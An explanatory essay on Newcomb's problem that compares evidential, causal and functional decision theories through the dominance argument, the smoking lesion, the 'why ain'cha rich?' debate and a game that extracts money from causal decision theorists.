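# Why problems with accurate predictors favour one-boxing decision theories over causal decision theory

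## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do decision theories disagree about it?

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anyone or anything that makes choices, should choose when it is uncertain what will result. In the standard treatment, the agent picks an act, the world is in some state that the agent knows only in part, and the act and state together determine the outcome. In many textbook examples, the state is tomorrow's weather or the result of a coin toss, which is unrelated to the agent's choice. Newcomb's problem replaces the coin with a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice and arranges the outcomes based on that forecast before the agent chooses. Two principles that rarely conflict elsewhere then recommend opposite choices, and philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which one to follow.

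The puzzle is artificial, but it raises the general question of whether a rational agent should consider what her acts cause or what they indicate.

### The boxes and the payoffs

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts how Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993. His 1974 restatement appeared in *Scientific American* in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, alongside his comments on readers' letters.

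An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the second box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A Being with a long record of correct predictions has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the second box if it expected her to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected her to take both. It also left the box empty if it expected her to decide by some random event, so she can't get around the prediction by tossing a coin. The agent knows all of this, and the Being knows that she knows it.

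| | Predictor expected one-boxing (second box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (second box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the second box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote of "enormous confidence" in the Being's predictions but gave no figure for their accuracy. Later writers usually give one, and they make the first box transparent and the second opaque. For example, *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a predictor who has been right 99% of the time.

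### Expected utility and two ways to compute it

Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. For simplicity, let one dollar be one unit of it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails therefore has an expected utility of 10. In general, for an act a with possible outcomes o₁, o₂ and so on,

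EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ if a) × U(oⱼ)

and the agent should choose the act for which this sum is largest. Both main schools accept the formula. What separates them, on Yudkowsky and Soares's analysis, is how to read the "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads it as ordinary conditional probability:

EU_EDT(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | a) × U(oⱼ)

The bar means "given". P(o | a) is the probability of o and a together, divided by the probability of a. An EDT agent asks what she should expect to be true on learning that she had done a. (The division requires that a have some probability above zero, so an agent already certain that she will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing at all.)

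Causal decision theory (CDT) reads the "if" as a question about effects:

EU_CDT(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | do(a)) × U(oⱼ)

The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It works on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. To apply do(a), one sets the act to a, follows the arrows leading out of it, and recalculates every variable they reach. All other variables keep their probabilities.

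In Newcomb's problem, an agent's predisposition influences both her act and the predictor's forecast. The forecast determines the contents of the opaque box, and those contents and the act together determine the payoff. Conditioning on one-boxing makes a full box likely, because the act is evidence of a one-boxing predisposition, which makes a favourable forecast likely. Intervening on the act with the do-operator cuts the link between predisposition and act. The act is then not evidence about the forecast, so the probability of a full box does not change.

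Now let the predictor's accuracy be p, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An EDT agent compares

one-boxing: p × 1,000,000

two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, so the predictor's accuracy p only has to be above 0.5005, barely better than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and saw no further problem. Nozick pointed out that their threshold holds only if utility is linear in money. An agent who cares much less about the last few hundred thousand dollars than about the first will have a different threshold.

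A CDT agent starts from the probability that the box is already full, say q, and holds it constant across both acts:

one-boxing: q × 1,000,000

two-boxing: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of q. The predictor's accuracy may affect q, since an agent who expects to two-box should think the box is probably empty, but it doesn't change the $1,000 difference. Two-boxing still ranks higher even if the agent is certain that the prediction is correct, a point for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* cites the philosopher Howard Sobel.

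CDT was a response to Nozick's puzzle. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested weighting outcomes by the probability of conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978, distinguishing an act's "value", which is how welcome the news of it would be, from its "utility", which is how well it brings about what the agent wants. Brian Skyrms and Lewis soon published versions that put the causal information into the description of the states instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these formulations agree in their recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, and all favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

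### The dominance argument

The CDT answer can be reached without probabilities. One act dominates another when it leads to a better outcome in every possible state. In the table above, two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 rather than nothing if it is empty. The contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so in either case she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than she would have got by taking one.

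The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* strengthens the point by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box, wants the agent to do well, and can signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows the advice without receiving it, and it seems perverse to act against what she knows a better-informed well-wisher would advise. Oddly, EDT also implies that if the predictor threatened to reveal the contents unless the agent paid £100,000, she should pay to stay ignorant. She would take both boxes once she saw the contents, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

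However, dominance reasoning can go badly wrong. Suppose a student reasons that whether she passes her exam or fails it, she would rather have had fun than studied. She concludes that she should not study. This is a mistake because studying changes her chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts, and the two schools disagree about what kind of independence is required.

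Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, meaning that each state must be equally likely whichever act the agent performs. The contents of the opaque box don't meet this requirement, because the box is far more likely to be full given one-boxing. If the states are instead "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong", they can be probabilistically independent of the act, but neither act dominates. One-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000 if the prediction is correct, while two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing nothing if it is wrong. Causal theorists reply that causal independence is what matters, and that the contents of the box have it, so each camp can accuse the other of the student's error.

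The same clash arises in the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory, which is the study of how agents choose when each one's outcome also depends on what the others do. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the following table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
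| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting dominates because it gives a player 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Yet two players who follow dominance get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. EDT and CDT agree on defecting in the ordinary dilemma, where one player's choice is no evidence about the other's, but they can disagree when the players are alike. Lewis observed in 1979 that a dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them, because one twin's cooperation is evidence of the other's but does not cause it. If the twins make the same choice with probability r, an EDT agent calculates an expected value of 3r for cooperating and 5(1 − r) + r for defecting. The EDT agent therefore cooperates when r exceeds 5/7, about 71%, while a CDT agent defects for any value of r.

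### How opinion divides

Nozick counted the first 148 letters from *Scientific American* readers who tried to resolve the paradox. Eighty-nine favoured one box, 37 favoured both, five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that such a predictor could not exist. Professional philosophers lean the other way, though not by much. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.03% accept or lean towards two boxes, 31.19% accept or lean towards one, and 30.81% gave another answer. The figures total slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. They cover 1,071 people and exclude another 714, two fifths of all respondents, who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough.

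Two-boxing was the more popular answer in the survey, but it fell well short of a majority, so it cannot be called the consensus of the profession. Neither the survey nor the count of letters shows which answer is right, and the letter-writers were a self-selected group.

### The smoking lesion, and why one-boxers looked beyond EDT

One-boxers can already appeal to EDT, which is simpler than CDT because it needs no account of causation. They also point out that one-boxers end up richer. But the reasoning behind EDT's answer seems absurd in other cases.

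In an early example from Nozick, a man does not know which of two men is his father. Only one of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their thirties and also disposes them to scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence of the fatal gene. The son's choice may change everyone's estimate of who his father is, but it does not change who his father is. Nozick concluded that a mere correlation between acts and states is not enough to set dominance aside. But he cautioned that a clear case does not decide a hard one merely by resembling it, and that anyone who draws the parallel must explain why the hard case seems harder.

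Later writers most often use the smoking lesion example, which Skyrms published in 1980. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking itself is harmless, but an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

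Much as in Newcomb's problem, something outside the agent's causal control determines whether she gets the million, and she chooses whether to take a sure thousand. An EDT agent refrains from smoking if smokers' chance of escaping cancer is lower than abstainers' by more than 0.001, because that gap multiplied by $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000. (The threshold of 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem reflects the same gap, since 0.5005 and 0.4995 differ by 0.001.) She gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence of a disease, whereas a CDT agent smokes because smoking has no effect on whether she gets it.

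Statisticians call this pattern confounding. A common cause produces an association between two things that do not affect each other. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) explains that the quantity in EDT's rule corresponds to the average utility among people in a population who in fact smoke, while CDT's corresponds to the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone in it smoke. CDT's quantity looks like the relevant one for someone deciding whether to smoke in the lesion world.

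Defenders of EDT reply with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has the evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. Given what she knows, cancer is equally probable whether or not she smokes, so EDT favours smoking too. Ellery Eells developed the fullest version of this defence. But the defence also removes EDT's reason to one-box, because an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires knows the common cause of her act and the predictor's forecast, and one-boxing then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. On Eells's account, an EDT agent smokes and also takes both boxes.

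Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem alike, either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and refraining. Yudkowsky disputed this with a thought experiment about precommitments, steps taken in advance that bind an agent to a later act. A CDT agent would accept a chance to bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, because this causes the box to be full, but she would decline a chance to bind herself not to smoke before the cancer spreads, because this does nothing for her health. By CDT's own standard, the two problems therefore differ in some way that bears on choice. This gives one-boxers a reason to look for a theory that treats predictors and lesions differently, which EDT does not do, with or without the tickle defence. It does not yet show that an agent who made no such commitment should one-box,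 and causal theorists deny that she should.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. In 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory (TDT), which treats a choice as the output of a computation. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev did most of the work on ambient decision theory (ADT), a variant of UDT from around the same time.

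## Why does one-boxing pay, and is it fair to judge decision theories by that?

One-boxers argue that their choice is rational because they usually leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists do not dispute these payoffs. In *Riches and Rationality*, which presents the debate as a dialogue, the two-boxer Chloe tells the one-boxer Erica that she would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose correctly. The two sides disagree about which comparison of payoffs shows that a choice was rational.

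### Acts, dispositions and methods

If 1,000 people one-box and 1,000 two-box, and the predictor is right about 990 in each group, the one-boxers again average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. If everyone had chosen the other way with the contents of the boxes unchanged, the one-boxers would have averaged $991,000 and the two-boxers $10,000.

| | Boxes prepared for the one-boxers (990 of 1,000 full) | Boxes prepared for the two-boxers (10 of 1,000 full) |
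|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes only the opaque box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Everyone takes both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

When we compare acts, we hold the contents of the boxes fixed, so we stay within one column, where two-boxing always gains $1,000. When we compare dispositions, we compare what people tend to choose, which the predictor detects before filling the boxes. The comparison is then between the top left and bottom right cells, and one-boxers come out $979,000 ahead. Their boxes contain $980,000 more, but they lose $1,000 by leaving the transparent box behind.

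One can also compare decision theories across many problems, since a theory may gain money in one problem but lose more in another. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who faces Newcomb's problem and then the smoking lesion. Smoking doesn't affect her chance of cancer, so only the $1,000 it is worth to her counts. On average, a CDT agent gets a total of $12,000 from the two problems, an EDT agent who refrains from smoking gets $990,000, and an agent who one-boxes and smokes gets $991,000.

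The case for one-boxing theories rests on comparing dispositions and methods, because comparing acts favours two-boxing. A CDT agent can therefore want to be bound to one-boxing before the prediction and still take both boxes afterwards if nothing binds her.

### The taunt and the reply

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so smart. Lewis reported this taunt, which gave the argument its name, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis, a two-boxer, replied that his side never had any choice about whether to have a million. Their boxes held no millions when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He took the point from Gibbard and Harper, who concluded that if a good predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrationality will be richly rewarded. Lewis preferred the word "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the one-boxer's choice caused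 the money to appear.

James Joyce defended the same reply in 1999, using a version of the story that makes it more persuasive. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday on your way to the bank and offers you a $1,000 note. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse the note, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Greene (2018) observes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that this version makes clear how little refusing the note can do for your account balance.

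Lewis wanted to show that for every theory of rationality, some contrived problem leaves its followers poor, so that being poor in one would embarrass nobody. He could not show this for EDT, and he did not think that he had refuted the one-boxers. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for someone he expects to make the choice that EDT rejects. If EDT rejects one-boxing, then one-boxing is a sign of the million, so EDT recommends it after all. If EDT rejects two-boxing, it recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If EDT ranks the two choices equally, the predictor never leaves the million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000 and the choices are not equal. Each case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor could exist. An EDT agent can still end up unexpectedly poor, but she never knowingly passes up the choice that signals wealth.

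Lewis called the result a standoff. It favours EDT less than it may seem to, because EDT defines the rational choice as the one that signals the best outcome. Announcing a large enough reward for a choice therefore makes that choice rational by EDT's definition.

Some statements of the argument are circular in a similar way. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, say the challenge rests on the fact that we may know in advance that acts conforming to EDT have the better return. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, objects that the "expected return" of an act, in this sense, is its expected utility as EDT computes it. Anyone who says that rational agents maximise expected return has therefore assumed EDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same objection to the word "foreseeably" in Ahmed's version.

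Wells gives one-boxers a better version of the argument, as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer on average, and the proposed explanation is that they choose rationally while two-boxers do not. This doesn't assume EDT, but causal theorists can look for another explanation of the difference. In *Richness and rationality* (2018), Adam Bales argues that this reasoning leads to deadlock and doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate, much as Lewis had thought.

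### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

One-boxing may pay because the game favours bad reasoners. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that such games are easy to invent. For example, a predictor could enrich people who always pick the option whose name comes first in the alphabet, and punish everyone else. Nobody would adopt the alphabetical rule because of that reward. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is similarly contrived and happens to suit EDT.

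They give two answers. The first is that a reward for irrationality can explain why a theory succeeds in one odd case when it fails elsewhere, as alphabetical choice does almost everywhere. They also count EDT's advice not to smoke in the lesion problem as an independent failure. But FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Dismissing its success in Newcomb's problem as a reward for irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute.

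The second answer is that Newcomb's predictor responds to what she expects people to choose, while the alphabetical predictor responds to how they choose. Newcomb's predictor fills the box for anyone she expects to one-box, whether that person is following a theory or dislikes carrying two boxes. The alphabetical predictor would punish someone who picked the same option for another reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is unfair to reward or punish agents for their decision procedures, but not for their predicted acts.

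This answer works against anyone who claims that the predictor is looking for irrational people, but it is less effective against Lewis. Greene reads Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper, as claiming only that the predictor rewards a predicted act and that this act is irrational. On that reading, it doesn't matter that the predictor ignores the agent's reasons, since the two-boxer still had no million to take. Greene thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents end up worse off in Newcomb's problem, without blaming the predictor to make this easier to accept.

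### What makes a problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair, but it is unfair to reward an agent for following EDT, or to reward her in an unrelated situation because she would two-box in Newcomb's problem.

Some such restriction is necessary because no theory can do best in every possible situation, since someone could always penalise people simply for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT appears to do at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem, and say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it does worse. They concede that they have no formal definition of fairness, and a footnote in their paper shows why one is hard to find.

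The footnote describes a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Suppose each player presses a left or a right button, the copy faces the same choice, and players who press the same button as the copy pay a fine. An FDT agent always presses the same button as her copy, so she always pays the fine, while a CDT agent might avoid it. The fine depends only on which button the player presses, not on how she reasons, so the game is fair under a literal reading of the definition, even though FDT agents lose it.

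Yudkowsky and Soares find the game intuitively unfair to the FDT agent. They would compare her result with a CDT agent's result in the corresponding game, where the copy is of a CDT agent. But they do not know how to find the corresponding game in general, or whether one always exists.

We could instead require that any copy or predictor be modelled on whoever is playing, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem is, but this would exclude too many problems. Agents often have to deal with others who decide by some fixed method, and a decision theory should cover those cases. Under this requirement, the button game would penalize people for acting like their own copies, so every agent who chooses deterministically would lose, whatever her theory. Greene proposes the condition that the rewards make no essential reference to the theory the agent employs. The button game seems to meet this condition,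 because a CDT agent who presses the copy's button pays the same fine.

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, raises a more basic objection about the word "depends". If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends not only on her behaviour but also on the contents of the opaque box, which she can't control. FDT comes out ahead only if the prediction counts as depending on the agent's choice without being caused by it. Schwarz grants that there may be a reading of "depends" on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, but he thinks it is tailored to FDT. The definition therefore can't serve as a neutral test, because applying it requires first deciding which kind of dependence matters, and that is most of what the theories disagree about.

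### Unequal opportunities

Wells develops the causal theorist's explanation of the wealth gap without blaming the predictor. In his "Bluecomb" problem, a reliable observer looks at the agent's eyes and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if they are blue. The blue-eyed agent, Blue, always takes only that box and usually gets $1,000,000. The green-eyed agent, Green, takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but he wastes $1,000 every time by leaving the second box. Green could not have done better with the boxes he was given.

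Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan. The predictor fills the box if the scan detects a neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On this account, one-boxers are richer because people with E usually face a full box. This explains the $980,000 difference between the columns in the table above, so only the $1,000 difference within each column reflects how well anyone chose.

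The analogy is weaker than it looks if the predictor forecasts by working through the agent's reasoning. Green's eyes would be green whatever he decided and however he reached the decision, whereas a good model of an agent's reasoning would give a different forecast if that reasoning led to a different choice. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference to distinguish predictors from lesions, and a scan for a property that merely accompanies one-boxing looks more like a lesion. A causal theorist will find the difference irrelevant, because the box is already full or empty in either case. But Bluecomb can't settle the matter for someone who thinks modelling a choice differs from observing a trait.

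Wells still allows that wealth can be evidence of rationality. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and people may either take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Those who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and those who pay lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of a good box, so the difference shows who chose well. If the "why ain'cha rich?" argument is sound only when opportunities are equal, the next step is to look for a problem with equal opportunities in which EDT and CDT disagree.

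### Cases in which EDT agents end up poorer

In *No Regrets* (2007), Frank Arntzenius had already dismissed the taunt as an objection to CDT and tried to turn it against EDT, using a case in which EDT agents seem bound to lose money. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game, the agent must either risk $2 to win $1 on the Yankees or risk $1 to win $2 on the Red Sox. Before she chooses, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win or lose her bet.

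Suppose a predictor tells a bettor before each game whether she will win her bet. A winning bet pays $2 on the Red Sox or $1 on the Yankees, and a losing bet costs $1 on the Red Sox or $2 on the Yankees. Whichever news she gets, the Red Sox bet is $1 better, so an EDT agent always backs the Red Sox. The Red Sox lose nine games in ten, so she loses 70 cents a game on average. A CDT agent who has no prior opinion about which bet she will place treats the predictor's news as irrelevant to who will win the game. She therefore backs the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

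Ahmed and Price objected that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells accepts that the example fails and says that it confuses two points of view. Backing the Red Sox looks worse before the agent learns whether she will win or lose her bet, but EDT does not recommend it at that stage. EDT recommends it only after she learns this, when it looks better. Red Sox backers make more than Yankees backers among people who know that they will win, and lose less among people who know that they will lose. CDT's advice is also less stable than Arntzenius needs. A CDT agent who knows that she will lose, and expects to back the Yankees, should infer that the Red Sox will win and want to switch.

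Schwarz is not satisfied with this defence, because it calculates expected payoffs at the moment of decision using ordinary conditional probabilities, and so judges EDT by EDT's own rule. The original taunt seemed to need no such assumption, since it only compared how much money people had after many rounds. Anyone who insists on that test must accept that the person who backs the Red Sox every time ends up poor.

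Wells's own case, "Newcomb Coin Toss", avoids the confusion by adding a stage. A fair coin again determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, and the agent may take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether she will buy and sets a light as follows.

| | Forecast: takes it for free | Forecast: buys it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | On or off at random |
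| Box holds the bill | On or off at random | Light off |

The agent may look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. Suppose the predictor never errs. If the light is on, buying the box is a sure sign of the cheque and a net gain of $3,000. Taking it for free carries a one-in-three chance of the bill, so the expected gain is about $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free is a sure sign of the bill and a $4,000 loss, while buying it has an expected loss of about $3,667. An EDT agent who looks will therefore buy the box whatever she sees, and lose $2,000 on average. Because she foresees this, she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

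Both agents had an even chance of a cheque, so Wells concludes that this time the poorer agent did choose badly. Ahmed replied in 2020 that the comparison is still unfair. At the first stage, each agent knows that she will later follow her own theory, EDT or CDT, so the two have different evidence about what will happen. Weatherson answers in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where a committed one-boxer expects a full box and a committed two-boxer expects an empty one. If such differences make a comparison unfair, they also rule out the argument for one-boxing.

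Weatherson adds a game in which the agents' beliefs do not differ in this way. A coin lands heads or tails. Chooser sees it and plays Up or Down. Demon sees only the move and tries to guess the coin, having already predicted, almost infallibly, what Chooser would do on heads and what she would do on tails. If the move tells Demon nothing, or surprises him, he guesses at random. Chooser's payoffs are:

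| Coin | Move | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone plays Up on heads. On tails, an EDT agent expects Demon to have predicted whichever move she makes. Demon would then learn nothing about the coin from Up, which would be worth 34 on average, while Down would reveal that the coin landed tails and be worth 44. She plays Down, and over many games she averages 42. Weatherson compares her with an agent who follows Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT, which adds up what each move would earn under the two possible predictions. The totals are 74 for Up and 66 for Down, so this agent plays Up on tails as well. Demon can then learn nothing from the move, and the agent gets the 400 often enough to average 127.

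He does not offer this as a reason to adopt Gallow's theory. If the 400 were anything below 60, Gallow's theory would still recommend Up, but the EDT agent would have the higher average. The size of that prize matters only on heads, and the two theories disagree only on tails, so which theory looks better by the test of wealth depends on a number that is irrelevant to the case where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot coherently rely on the argument.

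He leaves open whether it is available to theories that do not judge a move only by what can still follow from it. That exception matters for the theories that one-boxers developed after EDT. An agent who compared complete strategies before the coin toss would find that Up in both cases averages 127, Up on heads and Down on tails 42, Down on heads and Up on tails 14, and Down in both cases 11. She would play Up in both cases, and she would change strategy if the prize fell below 60. The wealth test is less of a problem for her because it measures much the same thing she tries to maximise.

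### Success-first theories

Greene defends the wealth test as a general method for decision theory. He calls theories "success-first" if they aim to make their followers do well, instead of starting from a particular definition of expected utility. He doesn't think Newcomb's problem vindicates EDT, because EDT's success there does not generalise. If the agent can see what is in both boxes before choosing, EDT recommends taking both, and EDT agents tend to be poor.

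Greene's model is the drug trial, in which a researcher varies the treatment and controls for everything else that might affect recovery. In decision theory, the trials are thought experiments. If we vary the act, two-boxing does better by $1,000. If we vary the agent's decision theory, theories that recommend one-boxing do far better, because the agent's theory affects the prediction. Both experiments measure causal effects, so in his view a supporter of one-boxing need not reject causal reasoning. The approach also gives the answer most people think is right in the smoking lesion case, since neither the act nor the theory affects who has the lesion.

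Greene requires that the agents in these trials have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and that nobody rewards or punishes them for the theory they use. He suggests that once differences in ability, belief and luck are removed, the agents who do best should be the most rational, and that it would be odd if being rational made anyone do worse. A causal theorist can answer that luck is still present, because a full box is good luck for someone who has just walked up to it, whatever caused it to be full.

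Schwarz makes a similar point. He allows that an engineer who wanted an agent to prosper over its lifetime might have reason to build in something other than CDT, and that selfish FDT agents may do better than selfish CDT agents on average. But he prefers to test theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he says he cannot prove it is the right one. Greene's drug trials don't prove that the other side's test is right either, because the choice of what to vary already determines the result.

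Success-first theories have their own difficulties, mostly about timing. David Gauthier proposed in the 1980s that an agent should carry out a plan if adopting it once maximised expected utility. This favours one-boxing if she evaluates the plan before the prediction and two-boxing if she evaluates it afterwards, but the proposal does not specify when she should evaluate it. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps to resolutions she has actually made, but someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her has made none. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory does not require an actual resolution. The agent follows the strategy she would have chosen from her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence.

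Greene argues that even this may fail to secure the million. If the agent evaluates the strategy by its causal effects, she needs to know, without any evidence, how likely it is that the prediction is still in the future. With a nearly perfect predictor, she should two-box if that probability is below about 0.001, and it is hard to see how she could assign the probability any value. Greene's own approach is also limited, because if the prediction took place before the agent was born, no theory she could adopt would have any causal effect on it. He says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not her rationality. He thought that FDT might solve the problem with Meacham's theory, because it is based on the output of the agent's decision function and not on times and causes, but he left that question to further tests.

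## What does a causal decision theorist lose to a rival who can predict it?

A two-boxer leaves Newcomb's problem $1,000 richer than she arrived. The predictor has taken nothing from her, and a causal theorist can say that she did the best she could with a poor offer. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game in which the CDT agent's choice is harder to defend this way. He could walk away at no cost, but he pays the predictor to play and on average gets back less than he paid. The predictor therefore has a profit motive for offering the game, unlike Newcomb's predictor, who gives money away.

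### Two boxes at a dollar each

A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, she predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she expected him to leave. So one box contains money if she expected him to buy, and both do if she expected him not to. The buyer and seller both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Whichever box the buyer takes has a 25% chance of holding the $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average. It costs $1, so he loses an average of $0.25. An EDT agent does this calculation and buys nothing.

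A CDT agent calculates differently, because his purchase has no effect on yesterday's prediction. He uses the probabilities he had before choosing. Let p₁ be his probability that the seller expected him to buy box 1, p₂ the same for box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither. Then

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one of them must be a half or more. A half chance of $3 is worth $1.50, so the buyer expects to gain at least $0.50 from at least one of the boxes after paying for it. This is true whatever he believes about the prediction. If he is sure that the seller expected him to buy box 1, for example, he values box 2 at $3.

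Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is worth $0.75, because his purchase is evidence about her prediction. He could foresee this change of mind, but foreseeing it does not alter what CDT recommends before he buys.

The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy. If she is right with probability ½ + ε, she profits from any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. With a prize of $2.10, the buyer values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys yields only about $0.95 on average.

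Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her $0.20. He cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday, and he predicts that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and many of them regard an agent who accepts one as incoherent. An EDT agent who knew on Monday that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is Tuesday's purchase, not Monday's reasoning.

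### Replies for the buyer

The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance, and people are poor at being unpredictable. This makes it harder for a causal theorist to deny that anyone could predict a true CDT agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against humans and, by October 2020, had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. A seller who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can predict it perfectly, and Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to conclude that such a program cannot follow CDT.

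If the seller could not predict how a coin would land, a buyer who tossed one to choose a box would find money at least half the time and gain at least $0.50 on average. However, CDT never ranks tossing the coin above taking the better-looking box. At most it ranks them equally, and an extra cent in one box may be enough to break the tie. A seller who can see whether the buyer tosses a coin can also empty both boxes when he does. Tossing then loses money, so the buyer goes back to choosing without it.

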